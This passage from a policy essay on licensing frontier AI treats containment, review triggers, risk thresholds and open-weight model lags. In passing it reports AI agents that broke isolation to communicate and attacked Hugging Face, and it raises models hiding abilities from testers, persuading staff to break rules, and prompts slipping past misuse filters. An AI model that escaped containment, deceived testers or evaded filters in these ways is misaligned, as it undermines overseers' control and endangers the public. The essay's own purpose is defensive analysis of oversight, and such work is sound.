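Software permissions are the most doubtful, because finding flaws in software is one of the skills that might jump. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but the agents found a way to communicate. Having a person approve each action works as long as that person can understand the action, but a stronger agent may write code too long or too subtle for anyone to check. Keeping a system off every network is harder to defeat by hacking, but people must still carry its work in and out, and a persuasive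 system may talk them into breaking the rules.

A limit on speed instead bounds the number of actions a system can take before people stop it. If the system can take at most $r$ actions an hour and people need $\tau$ hours to notice a problem and stop it, that number is at most $r \times \tau$. At a steady rate, a billion requests a year is about 114,000 an hour, so if the developer needs a day to react, the system will have handled about 2.7 million requests. A jump in capability can make each of those requests more harmful, but it can't increase their number unless the system gets control of the limit or finds other computers to run on.

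*How to not build AGI*, part of an essay that argues against building AI that combines very high capability, autonomy and generality, proposes building some of these limits into the chips. For example, each chip could have a fixed list of the other chips it may connect to and a maximum speed at which it runs a model. An attacker would often have to break the hardware as well as the software. The essay notes that similar security features in phones have generally proved quite secure. That is encouraging, but the phones faced human attackers, and nobody has shown that such chips would withstand an AI system that is better at hacking than any person.

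A developer can test its barriers by attacking them with a stronger system than the one they must contain. This works for an older model, because newer ones are available. For the most capable model in the world there is no stronger attacker, so testers have to make the attack easier. They could give the model the barriers' source code, remove its refusals and allow it far more computation than any customer could buy. If it still can't get out, the authority has some evidence that the barriers would survive a moderate jump in capability.

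The authority shouldn't treat a jump in capability and a failure of the barrier as independent events. Reactor experts had to drop a similar assumption in 1966, when they realised that a melting core could breach the containment. If a new version of the agent is suddenly better at hacking, it is more likely to get outside its limits and could do more damage once it does.

Limits on what a model can access do little to stop it from sharing harmful knowledge. A model with no tools can still explain how to make a dangerous virus, and a person can follow the instructions. The authority would have to limit who may ask such questions, and that depends on identity checks and filters that people will try to evade.

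Restrictions also make a system less useful. A coding agent that can't reach live systems can't repair one in an emergency, so developers and their customers will keep asking for wider permissions. The authority should recalculate $V$ each time it grants them.

### Taking smaller steps

A capability jump between two versions of a model surprises forecasters, but it puts the public at risk only if someone deploys the new version before measuring it. An authority can reduce that risk by approving less at a time. It can issue short-term licences, require a test of each version before deployment, and limit the initial release to a few customers. $c_{\max}$ is then a condition on each version instead of a forecast for the whole year.

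The margins below, calculated from the margin formula for a jump of four and a doubling time of four months, show what short licences can and can't do.

| Length of licence | Growth during the licence | Margin needed with a jump of four |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 times | 32 |
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 11.3 |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | 6.7 |
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 4.8 |

Shortening the licence allows a much smaller margin because it removes nearly all of the allowance for smooth growth, but the margin must still be at least as large as the jump.

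Shorter licences also reduce the time that the public is exposed to an unnoticed jump. If a jump is equally likely on any day and the next review always detects it, the average wait is six months under a one-year licence and about two weeks under a monthly one. Releasing a new version to 1% of customers first would cut the harm during that stage to about 1% of what a full release would cause, if harm is proportional to use. That assumption is fair for mistakes but poor for attacks, because 1% of a million customers is 10,000 people, and a single criminal among them may be enough.

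*How to not build AGI* extends the idea of small steps with what it calls metering. A regulator would license a set amount of computation, and the model would need new permission to run beyond it. The coding agent's cap of 10 trillion tokens a year is about 27 billion a day, so the regulator could give permission one day at a time. The advantage is that the model stops if the regulator does nothing, whereas under an ordinary licence someone has to notice the danger, prove it and order the developer to stop.

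An authority could also limit how much each version may differ from the last. It could easily check that a version used no more than twice the training computation of its predecessor, but GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training computation, so a jump in capability could go unnoticed. A limit on the measured gain would be better. If a version scored much higher than its predecessor on hacking tests, the developer would have to hold it back for a full analysis. This requires tests that the best models can still fail, and AISI's set of cyber tasks is already too easy to show how far ahead a new model is.

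Smaller steps may have to begin before release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for focusing on the moment of deployment. In older industries, a safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They compare AI with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because test planes didn't crash. *How to not build AGI* adds a practical reason to start early. Once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to leak or steal it.

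The comparison with engines is imperfect because aircraft engineers can usually explain why a design choice makes an engine stronger, while AI developers often can't say which training choice produced an ability. Developers can still pause training at set points to test for dangerous skills, which would catch some jumps before their own staff start using the model.

Frequent reviews can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. An authority with enough experts for one thorough review a year would gain little by doing 12 superficial ones instead.

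### Probabilities in place of a fixed limit

A different kind of reply accepts that capability may exceed any bound and asks how likely that is. A risk threshold limits the probability of a given amount of harm, so the authority requires

$$P(\text{harm} > H) \le p^*,$$

where $p^*$ is the highest probability it will accept. A jump is then one more event in the calculation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a jump past the bound is 5% a year, and that a catastrophe would follow one such jump in 1,000. The yearly risk from jumps is

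$$0.05 \times 0.001 = 5 \times 10^{-5},$$

or one in 20,000.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the regulator. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a yearly probability above one in 10,000 is unacceptable and below one in a million is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, even one in a billion is unacceptable. One in 20,000 is between the two British limits but 50,000 times the Swiss one.

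In many industries, when a risk falls between two such limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This rule suits jumps fairly well because the authority can require cheap precautions, such as keeping the coding agent off hospital networks, without first settling whether a jump is credible.

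The rule's weak point is the 5%. Koessler and colleagues explain that AI has caused few incidents to learn from, and that people don't understand well how these systems work or why they fail. Wisakanto and colleagues list capability jumps among the "known unknowns", which people know about but can't describe well because they lack comparable historical data. They also point out that an assessor can combine the failure rates of a power grid's generators, lines and transformers, but a neural network doesn't divide into parts like these.

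Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating within broad bands, such as a factor of ten, instead of giving exact probabilities. Suppose that assessors put the yearly chance of a jump between 1% and 10%, and the chance that a catastrophe follows between one in 10,000 and one in 100. The combined risk is then between one in a million and one in 1,000. The low end would just satisfy the British limit for acceptable risk, and the high end is ten times the level that Britain calls unacceptable. The bands reflect the assessors' uncertainty, but they are too wide to show whether the risk is acceptable. The chance that a catastrophe follows a jump is uncertain by a factor of 100, and the chance of the jump itself by a factor of only ten, so testing the barriers would help more than forecasting jumps.

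Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions about AI without determining them, at least until risk estimates improve. The thresholds would mainly help set limits on capability. Assessors first choose a tolerable risk, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and then look for the level of capability at which the risk becomes too high. Testers can compare a model with that level more reliably than they can estimate the risk directly. But the authority is then relying on a capability bound again. The probabilities help it decide where to set the bound but don't protect it from a jump in capability past that point.

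### When the analysis itself is wrong

A very low estimate of risk has a further problem, because the analysis behind it may contain a mistake. Ord and colleagues point out that a report can give only the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $p_{\text{sound}}$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ the risk if it isn't. The total risk is then

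$$p_{\text{sound}} \times (1 - f) + p_{\text{flawed}} \times f.$$

Suppose that a developer's safety case puts the risk at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

$$10^{-6} \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 10^{-4}.$$

The real risk is about 100 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the developer refined its estimate to one in a billion by the same methods, the total risk would hardly change.

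A 1% chance of a serious flaw is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider, which put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year, took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of failing somewhere.

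That collider had run for five years before two researchers noticed a flaw in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would have been here to observe the Earth if it had not survived. When the researchers corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The case supports both sides, because experts had missed an important flaw but fixing it didn't reveal any danger.

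Ord and colleagues also used Castle Bravo as an example and gave the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick now reject. The example still works, because the prediction was wrong whatever the cause. The accepted explanation was apparently wrong too, which further supports Ord and colleagues' point.

One objection is that an error could just as easily have made the estimate too high. That is true of moderate risks, but if the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that when an action has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, not acting seems just as likely to cause one.

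The result depends most on $p_{\text{flawed}}$, the chance of catastrophe if the analysis is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is. For a weak coding agent like dozens already in use, $p_{\text{flawed}}$ might be one in 100,000. Even a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed would then add only one in ten million to the risk. The argument matters much more for frontier models with abilities nobody has seen before, which are also the models most likely to have jumped in capability.

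Suppose a licensing authority accepts a risk of catastrophe of at most one in ten million a year and thinks that 1% of safety cases contain a serious flaw. The developer must then show that, even if its main argument fails, the chance of catastrophe is no more than about one in 100,000 a year. It can do so only with something that doesn't depend on the main argument, such as a barrier that holds even if the tests missed an ability.

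Adding a second, independent argument reduces the problem in the same way. If it also has a 1% chance of being wrong, both arguments fail in only one in 10,000 cases. In the earlier example, the total risk would fall from about one in 10,000 to about two in a million. But two arguments based on the same tests of the same model are not independent, because both would fail if the model hid an ability from the testers.

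Ord and colleagues also suggest splitting the assessment between a team that estimates the risk objectively and a team of devil's advocates that tries to demonstrate the risk. This resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues want authorities to review alongside a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence and other authorities have considered risk cases and rejected them. But Feakins and colleagues note that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the rejections are weak evidence against using both. A critic who looks only for ways the model could exceed its bound may find one that the developer had no reason to look for.

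### Refusing the licence

If nobody can defend a bound, the authority can refuse the licence. *How to not build AGI* would make refusal the default for the most capable systems. It proposes tiers of licences, from notification for weak systems to quantitative guarantees of safety, security and control before anyone develops the strongest ones. The argument from flawed analysis supports some of this caution, but it also shows that such guarantees would be hard to give, because a claimed risk of one in a billion means little if the argument behind it has a 1% chance of being wrong.

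Refusal deprives the public of the system's benefits, and the activity may move elsewhere. *How to not build AGI* acknowledges that people can generally get round a local ban on developing a technology by moving, and therefore calls for an international agreement on the most dangerous systems. But refusal can still be worthwhile even if some activity moves. Suppose the coding agent would bring benefits of $1.44 billion a year and cause expected damage of $2 billion. The table shows what happens if refusal sends some of the use to a foreign service.

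| After refusal | Damage avoided | Benefits lost | Net effect of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches to the foreign service | $2 billion | $1.44 billion | Gain of $560 million |
| 30% of the use moves to an equally safe service | $1.4 billion | $1.01 billion | Gain of $390 million |
| 30% of the use moves to a service that is twice as harmful | $800 million | $1.01 billion | Loss of $210 million |

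If the foreign service is equally safe, refusal is still worthwhile, though it achieves less. Refusal backfires only if the foreign service is sufficiently less safe. An authority told that "they will only go elsewhere" should therefore ask how safe the alternative is and how many people would use it.

A licence to deploy is also harder to escape than a ban on development. A company that moves abroad still needs permission to sell a hosted service to customers in the country it left. This doesn't hold for open-weight models, which anyone can download from wherever they are published.

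Often the authority needs to refuse only the part of an application that it can't bound. It could license the current version but not a year of unspecified updates, or allow a hosted service but not a release of the weights. The developer can apply again when it has a new version to test.

### Which replies work for which licence?

| What the licence covers | Where a jump could come from | What protects the public |
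|---|---|---|
| One fixed, hosted model | New prompts, tools or harnesses | A margin, limits on access, and the power to switch the model off |
| One fixed, open-weight model | The same, plus retraining by users | Only a wide margin, set before release |
| A hosted model with later updates | Any new version | Tests of each version before deployment, short licences, limits on access, and a margin as large as a plausible jump |
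| A class of models | Any new technique, at any company | None of the replies, unless the authority also examines each model |

The objection that capability can jump is weakest when a licence covers a fixed, hosted model. Testers can measure the model, the developer can restrict it, and the authority can suspend the licence the same day if someone discovers a new way to get more capability out of it.

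An open-weight model is also fixed, but the authority cannot rely on any response that requires acting after release, so it should approve only models that are very far from the unacceptable level.

For a hosted model that receives updates, the bound can still work as a condition on each version, but a bound that only forecasts the next year of progress is unreliable. The rule is weakest between the end of training and the first thorough test, when the developer's staff may already be using a model whose abilities nobody has measured. A licence that covers internal use should therefore require the developer to keep each new version isolated until testing is finished.

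A licence for a whole class doesn't require anyone to test each new member, so the authority may first learn of a jump in capability from the harm it causes. Unless the class contains only systems far below any dangerous level, the authority should use the class to decide which models to examine, and should not approve the rest in advance.

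## When must the analysis be repeated?

Tests of each new version can catch a change in the model, but they miss changes in its surroundings. A bounding rule also assumes that those surroundings stay as they were when the authority set the bound (premise 3), and for AI that assumption may hold for only a few months. The authority therefore has to decide when to repeat its analysis of a system that the developer hasn't changed.

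### How an unchanged system can become more dangerous

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into attacks before users received the update. The model produced working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the victim had to click only once.

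Each published fix gave the model something new to attack until users had updated, so the harm it could do rose and fell with no change in its weights. The hypothetical coding agent could also become more or less dangerous in several ways, even if the developer doesn't change it.

| What changes | Effect on the coding agent | Who may find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a better harness | Users can complete longer attacks with it | Outside programmers and testers |
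| Other AI systems appear | An attacker gives the agent the innocent-looking parts of a job and another model the parts it refuses | Researchers who test models together |
| Attackers become stronger | A skilled gang starts opening accounts | Intelligence agencies and police |
| A thief copies the weights | The thief runs the agent without filters or caps | The developer, if anyone notices |
| Someone finds a weakness | A prompt that gets past the misuse filter spreads online | Users and security researchers |
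| Defences improve | Hospitals install updates sooner, so fewer attacks succeed | The hospitals and their suppliers |

Some of these changes happen quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that someone leaked Meta's Llama model online one week after Meta offered it to researchers on request.

The authority also has to repeat the analysis when people learn that they misjudged a danger, even if nothing in the surroundings has changed.

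### Adaptation

The last row of the table is an example of what Bernardi and colleagues call societal adaptation, reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has access to it. They describe a chain of events in which a developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harm occurs, and further damage follows. Adaptation acts on the last three steps.

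Their example is a criminal who uses a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make such attacks harder to attempt by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can make them less likely to succeed by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval to open sensitive files (defence). It can also limit the damage from a successful attack, for instance by keeping false documents among the real ones so that a buyer can't trust what was stolen (remedy).

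The effects of the three kinds of measure multiply. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $500,000, the damage is $50 million. Halving each of these numbers cuts the damage to an eighth, or $6.25 million, even though the model is as capable as before. An authority could then approve a system it would once have refused. But it should count only defences that are already working, because planned ones, such as training hospital staff next year, don't reduce the damage yet.

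Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation partly because controls on models will get harder to maintain. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Controls on models can also block useful work. For example, keeping virology out of a model prevents terrorists from using it to make a virus, but also prevents students and vaccine researchers from using it to study viruses.

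Helen Toner's 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* builds on the same fall in cost. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is at the time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. A government can keep track of who builds the newest models because they need huge computing clusters, but a fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap to reach. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land is a suspect. Controls would become more invasive and less effective every year.

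She proposes using the delay instead. An adaptation buffer is the period between a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and the time when it is widely available. Let $F$ be the warning before the first model has the capability, and $L$ the lag until open models have it too. If society needs $A$ months to prepare, it is exposed for

$$A - (F + L) \text{ months}$$

whenever that number is positive. Suppose that hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable equipment, forecasters give six months' warning, and open models follow after another six. The hospitals are then exposed for a year.

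Toner suggests lengthening the buffer through better forecasts and modest delays to open release, but admits that it may still be too short. In one of her examples, which matters a great deal for licensing, someone invents a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. For that capability $L$ is zero, because the weights are on people's computers before anyone knows what the models can do. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that escape human control.

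People disagree about whether defenders can use the time well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both may be right, since Hugging Face employs software engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack. An authority judging the coding agent should look at the slowest defenders the agent could reach.

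### Does a licence matter once open models catch up?

Developers sometimes argue that refusing a licence is pointless because people will soon be able to download something just as good, but that argument depends on how soon this will happen.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general capability by four months on average since January, or 8 points on its index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months. AISI compared each open model with the earlier closed model that performed about as well. The open model GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it on 70 short tasks, but on a simulated 32-step attack it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

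Later measurements are similar. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reported that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the lag on 3 December at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an estimate by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones. Mozilla also estimates that open models' time horizons double every 3.9 months and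 closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. These estimates are a weak basis for a forecast, because the best closed models are now too capable for METR's tests to measure well, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. If time horizons double every four months, a lead of four to seven months means the closed model can handle tasks 2 to 3.4 times as long as the open model can. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautions that its figure doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

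The lag is longer for someone who wants to run a model at home. The open model Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla suggests running it on 64 or more AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 below. But criminals can rent computers. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison. Safeguards hardly got in the way, because when DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, AISI just asked again.

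So the developer's argument is wrong about a new frontier model on the day of the decision, when no equally good model can be downloaded, but it becomes stronger later. If open models lag by six months, an equivalent will be available for the second half of a 12-month licence. If the authority withdrew the hosted coding agent's licence then, criminals could switch to the open model, and honest customers would lose a service they use.

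The best reply to this argument is that it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. Suppose an authority counts only the harm a system adds to what people can already do, and allows each new system to add up to $100 million a year. One company releases an open model that adds $90 million a year. That harm becomes part of the baseline, and the next company adds another $90 million. After ten such releases, the added harm totals $900 million a year, although every release passed.

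If open models already cause the harm, refusing the eleventh system prevents only what that system would add, so this reply doesn't establish that a refusal would help. It implies that the authority needs to limit total harm as well as the harm each new system adds, and that the earlier open releases were the ones to stop. A licensing law that exempts open models leaves the authority unable to control the baseline it uses for everyone else. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models have not so far covered open models, which would leave the same gap.

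An authority can reasonably ease the terms for a hosted system once an open equivalent exists, for example by raising its cap on requests. The expectation that an equivalent will appear soon is not a good enough reason. The authority should also keep cheap safeguards such as misuse filters and identity checks, because they still make a hosted agent harder for a criminal to use than an open model without them.

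### Reviews by date and by size of change

Older industries use several kinds of trigger for a new analysis. The US rule for chemical plants (40 CFR 68.36) combines two of them. The owner must review the worst-case analysis at regular intervals, and must redo it early if a change at the plant could greatly alter the distance at which escaping gas would be dangerous. Replacing the largest tank with a much bigger one could trigger an early review. New houses beside the fence would not trigger one, because they don't change how far the gas travels, so the owner need not account for them until the next regular review.

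To see how this design would work for AI, suppose that an authority chose a regular review every five years and an early one whenever the relevant quantity changed by a factor of two. Suppose also that what other AI systems can do doubles every four months. Five years then contain

$$\frac{60}{4} = 15 \text{ doublings},$$

which is growth of about 33,000 times. The regular review would be useless, and the factor-of-two trigger would require a new analysis every four months. If the developer had six months to complete each one, the next doubling would arrive before the last analysis was due.

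The four-month figure depends on treating capability as the equivalent of distance. Doubling the danger distance quadruples the area inside it, so a factor-of-two rule for gas may let the number of people at risk grow almost fourfold before it requires an early review. If capability is instead treated as the equivalent of the number of people at risk, the comparable growth is fourfold, which takes eight months.

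The harm from the licensed system may also grow more slowly than the capabilities of the systems around it. If each doubling of those capabilities makes the coding agent only 10% more harmful, its harm takes about 29 months to double. Nobody has measured this relationship for a real system, so four months is a sensible starting interval for a new licence. The authority can lengthen it if the first few reviews show little change.

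### Reviews after a modification

Under a rule for US nuclear plants (10 CFR 50.59), whether a change needs the NRC's approval depends on how it affects the safety analysis. The operator can make many changes on its own authority, but it needs approval first if a change would raise the likelihood or consequences of an accident more than minimally, or make a new kind of accident possible.

This would suit many updates to an AI product. The coding agent's developer could change the price or the layout of its website without asking. It would need approval to let the agent change live systems, because that creates a way to fail that nobody has analysed. Changes whose effect the developer can't predict, such as further training, are harder to judge. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case allows further training without a new case only up to about a tenth of the computation used in pre-training.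 Many of the techniques that made older models much more capable use less than a hundredth of that computation, so an authority should also limit how much test scores may rise without a new analysis.

Small changes can add up under such a rule. If ten updates each raise the expected harm by 8%, they more than double it, since $1.08^{10} \approx 2.16$, though each may look minimal. The developer should compare each new version with the one covered by the last full analysis, not with the previous one.

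The larger weakness is that a rule about modifications applies only when the operator modifies something. It would not have required a review when GLM-5.3 became able to attack browsers, even if the licensed coding agent used one of those browsers to read the web.

### Reviews of the whole system, and new evidence

Many countries require a periodic safety review of each nuclear plant, in which the operator compares the whole plant with current knowledge and standards. The review can catch changes that no single event made obvious.

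American nuclear regulators have relied heavily on backfitting, which means ordering improvements at plants that already have licences. According to the NRC's history of reactor regulation, older plants differed from newer ones, and research and experience raised safety questions that the older designs did not address. The Humboldt Bay 3 reactor in California started up in 1962. By 1976, regulators had required 22 upgrades there for problems common to several plants and another 42 for problems specific to its unusual design. When the AEC set standards for emergency cooling, one utility closed an old plant instead of paying for the changes.

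The standard for a licensed AI system should therefore be open to change after the authority grants the licence. If someone finds a prompt that gets past one company's misuse filter, the authority should ask every company with a similar filter to test it against that prompt. Licensees will object, as nuclear operators did, that upgrades are expensive and may do little good. This objection is weaker for a hosted AI system than for a reactor, because a company can often change a filter for all its customers at once.

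Fukushima shows that new evidence is no use if nobody has to act on it. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the plant and led to meltdowns. An earlier calculation by the plant's owner had put the possible height of a tsunami far above what the plant was designed to withstand, but the owner did not strengthen the defences in time. The plant kept running on the old estimate of the danger, though the danger itself had not changed.

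Kierans and colleagues think that people governing nuclear power in Japan overlooked unwelcome knowledge, and that this contributed directly to the disaster. A frontier developer could easily make the same mistake. Its researchers might find that the coding agent can break into hospital networks, and they might then call the result preliminary and order another study. A licence should therefore require the developer to send such a result to the authority before deciding whether to believe it. The licence should also set a date by which someone has to act.

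### Linking each claim to an indicator

A fixed schedule and a list of modifications both leave gaps. A dynamic safety case, which Cârlan and co-authors proposed in 2024, links each of its claims to an indicator that someone monitors. When an indicator crosses a set level, the developer has to re-examine the claim that depends on it. Part of the coding agent's case might look like the example below, in which the levels are invented.

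| Claim | Indicator | Level that reopens the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The misuse filter stops 99% of attempts | Weekly attacks by a hired team | More than 2% get through |
| Attackers can't afford more than 50 million tokens per task | Groups of accounts working on the same target | Any group that exceeds the limit |
| Most hospitals install urgent updates within 30 days | Scans of hospital networks | The typical delay passes 45 days |
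| No published harness greatly improves the agent | Monthly tests with the best public harness | Success on hacking tasks rises by half |

A change in one assumption doesn't require repeating the whole analysis. If hospitals become slower at installing updates, the developer re-examines the claims about hospitals without repeating the tests of the filter.

False alarms are a problem. If a safety case has 20 indicators, and each has a 1% chance every week of crossing its level by accident, the developer can expect about ten false alarms a year. Nobody could rely on the agent if each one suspended the licence, and staff who learned to ignore the alarms might miss a real one. An alarm should first lead to a quick check, and only a confirmed problem should affect the licence.

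The indicators can also be the wrong ones, because people can only monitor dangers they have thought of. A jump in capability may bring an ability that no claim mentions.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a broader duty. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer would write a "national security case", a safety case limited to the gravest threats. It would have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in that case to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. If the developer had claimed that its model can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure, and then found someone using it to plan an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack failed.

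Ortega borrows this from nuclear power, aviation and biology laboratories, where companies report near misses as well as accidents. In 2024, a US nuclear operator notified the NRC that a secondary containment, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had stopped working for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. After an incident, Ortega's agency could investigate the cause, with access to the model, and order the developer to amend its case.

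The proposal is easier to apply than rules based on whether an event "could plausibly" lead to serious harm, the test that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, uses to define an AI hazard. A company's staff may not know enough about water treatment to say whether an attack on a plant could plausibly succeed. They can more easily check whether the event contradicts something the company has already written down. The duty can also cover changes outside the model, since a harness published by a stranger may weaken a claim as much as a fault in the model does.

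But a company that has to report every weakened claim has a reason to make as few claims as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release to make sure it contains at least broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". Almost any serious hacking incident would weaken a claim like that. However, a broad claim also brings back some of the vagueness the proposal was meant to avoid.

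Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence has to be. This is easier to judge when the developer's claim includes a number. If the developer says that its filter stops 99% of misuse attempts, one attempt getting through is consistent with the claim. If 30 out of 1,000 get through, when about ten would be expected, the developer should report it. The authority should therefore insist on numbers wherever they can be measured.

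### Too many reviews or too few

Reviews take up experts' time, and a licence that is always under review is hard to build a business on. Long gaps leave dangers undetected. A simple model shows how the two costs compare. Suppose that a full review costs $R$, that dangerous changes occur $\lambda$ times a year, and that each does harm at a rate of $d$ a year until the next review finds it. If reviews are $T$ years apart, a change waits half that time on average, so the yearly cost is

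$$\frac{R}{T} + \frac{\lambda d T}{2}.$$

This is lowest when

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2R}{\lambda d}}.$$

Suppose that a review costs $2 million, one dangerous change occurs each year, and it does harm at a rate of $64 million a year. The best interval is then three months, with a total cost of $16 million a year. Yearly reviews would cost $34 million, because the harm lasts longer, and monthly ones about $27 million, mostly in fees.

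Because of the square root, the best interval is fairly insensitive to errors in the estimates. If the authority underestimates the harm by a factor of four, it reviews half as often as it should. But for the worst scenarios, $d$ may be uncertain by a factor of 100, which makes the best interval uncertain by a factor of ten. The formula then gives the authority little basis for choosing between monthly and yearly reviews.

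Triggers based on evidence catch some changes before the next scheduled review, so the full reviews can be further apart. For the coding agent, it would be reasonable to check the indicators every week, re-examine individual claims when an indicator crosses its threshold, and repeat the whole analysis every four months at first. Scheduled full reviews are still needed to catch dangers that nobody chose to monitor, and because a company that wants to avoid a review may fail to notice the evidence that would require one.

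### Who has to notice?

The developer is the obvious choice to monitor what happens inside its own system, because it sees the requests, knows which filters failed, and can test new harnesses on the agent. Ortega doesn't settle how hard a developer should have to look, such as whether it should search its records for misuse or may wait for complaints. This matters because a 24-hour deadline that starts at discovery gives a company an incentive to discover little. A licence should specify the monitoring required, and the authority should be able to penalise a developer for missing what that monitoring would have found.

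Liability gives developers another reason to repeat the analysis. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm that third parties cause if its security was inadequate, and they want AI companies to remain similarly responsible for misuse of their systems.

The authority is better placed than developers to monitor conditions outside the companies. Every licensee faces the same criminals, open models and slow hospitals, so separate assessments would duplicate work. Developers also have an interest in the result. They could seek easier terms by saying that open models have nearly caught up, or try to avoid new safeguards by saying that attackers are weak. The authority could publish one assessment every few months, based on tests such as AISI's and on what intelligence agencies can share. Each developer would then have to show how the assessment affects its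 own safety case.

Customers and outside researchers will often see a problem before either of them. Ortega notes that a reporting scheme may need a way for consumers and companies that build on a model to report incidents themselves.

### What happens to the licence in the meantime?

The system is already in use when a review begins, and the review takes time. The AEC let reactors keep running while its staff investigated a safety question common to several plants, as long as the problem did not seem to pose an undue risk to the public. This avoided power cuts over problems that turned out to be minor, but it also meant a plant could run for a long time with the question unresolved. The NRC later had a category for questions it expected to take more than six months to resolve. The capabilities of other AI systems may more than double in six months.

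Suspending the coding agent during every review would be a poor default. Its estimated benefits are $1.44 billion a year, so each week of suspension costs customers about $28 million. Suspension is worthwhile only if the expected weekly damage from leaving the agent running, allowing for the chance of a false alarm, is greater than that. If the evidence concerns hospital networks, the developer can instead block the agent's access to them the same day, and almost no customers will notice.

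The authority could therefore narrow the licence first and suspend it only if no narrower measure deals with the danger. The restriction should last until the developer shows that the claim still holds. If the developer misses the deadline, the permission that depends on the claim should lapse automatically. If the permission continued instead, the company would benefit from delay. At Fukushima, the plant kept running while the question of the higher tsunami was unresolved.

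None of this works for an open-weight model, because nobody can withdraw it. A later review can still warn hospitals to prepare and persuade the authority to refuse the next release. But the original analysis has to allow for surroundings that may become much worse after release.

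## What do current and proposed rules require?

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market and allowed them back 19 days later, without publishing a worst case for either decision. Bills in Congress would put more of the reasoning into law. Most describe a harm too severe to accept but set no limit on its probability, and few would reopen a decision because a model's surroundings had changed.

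### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 episode

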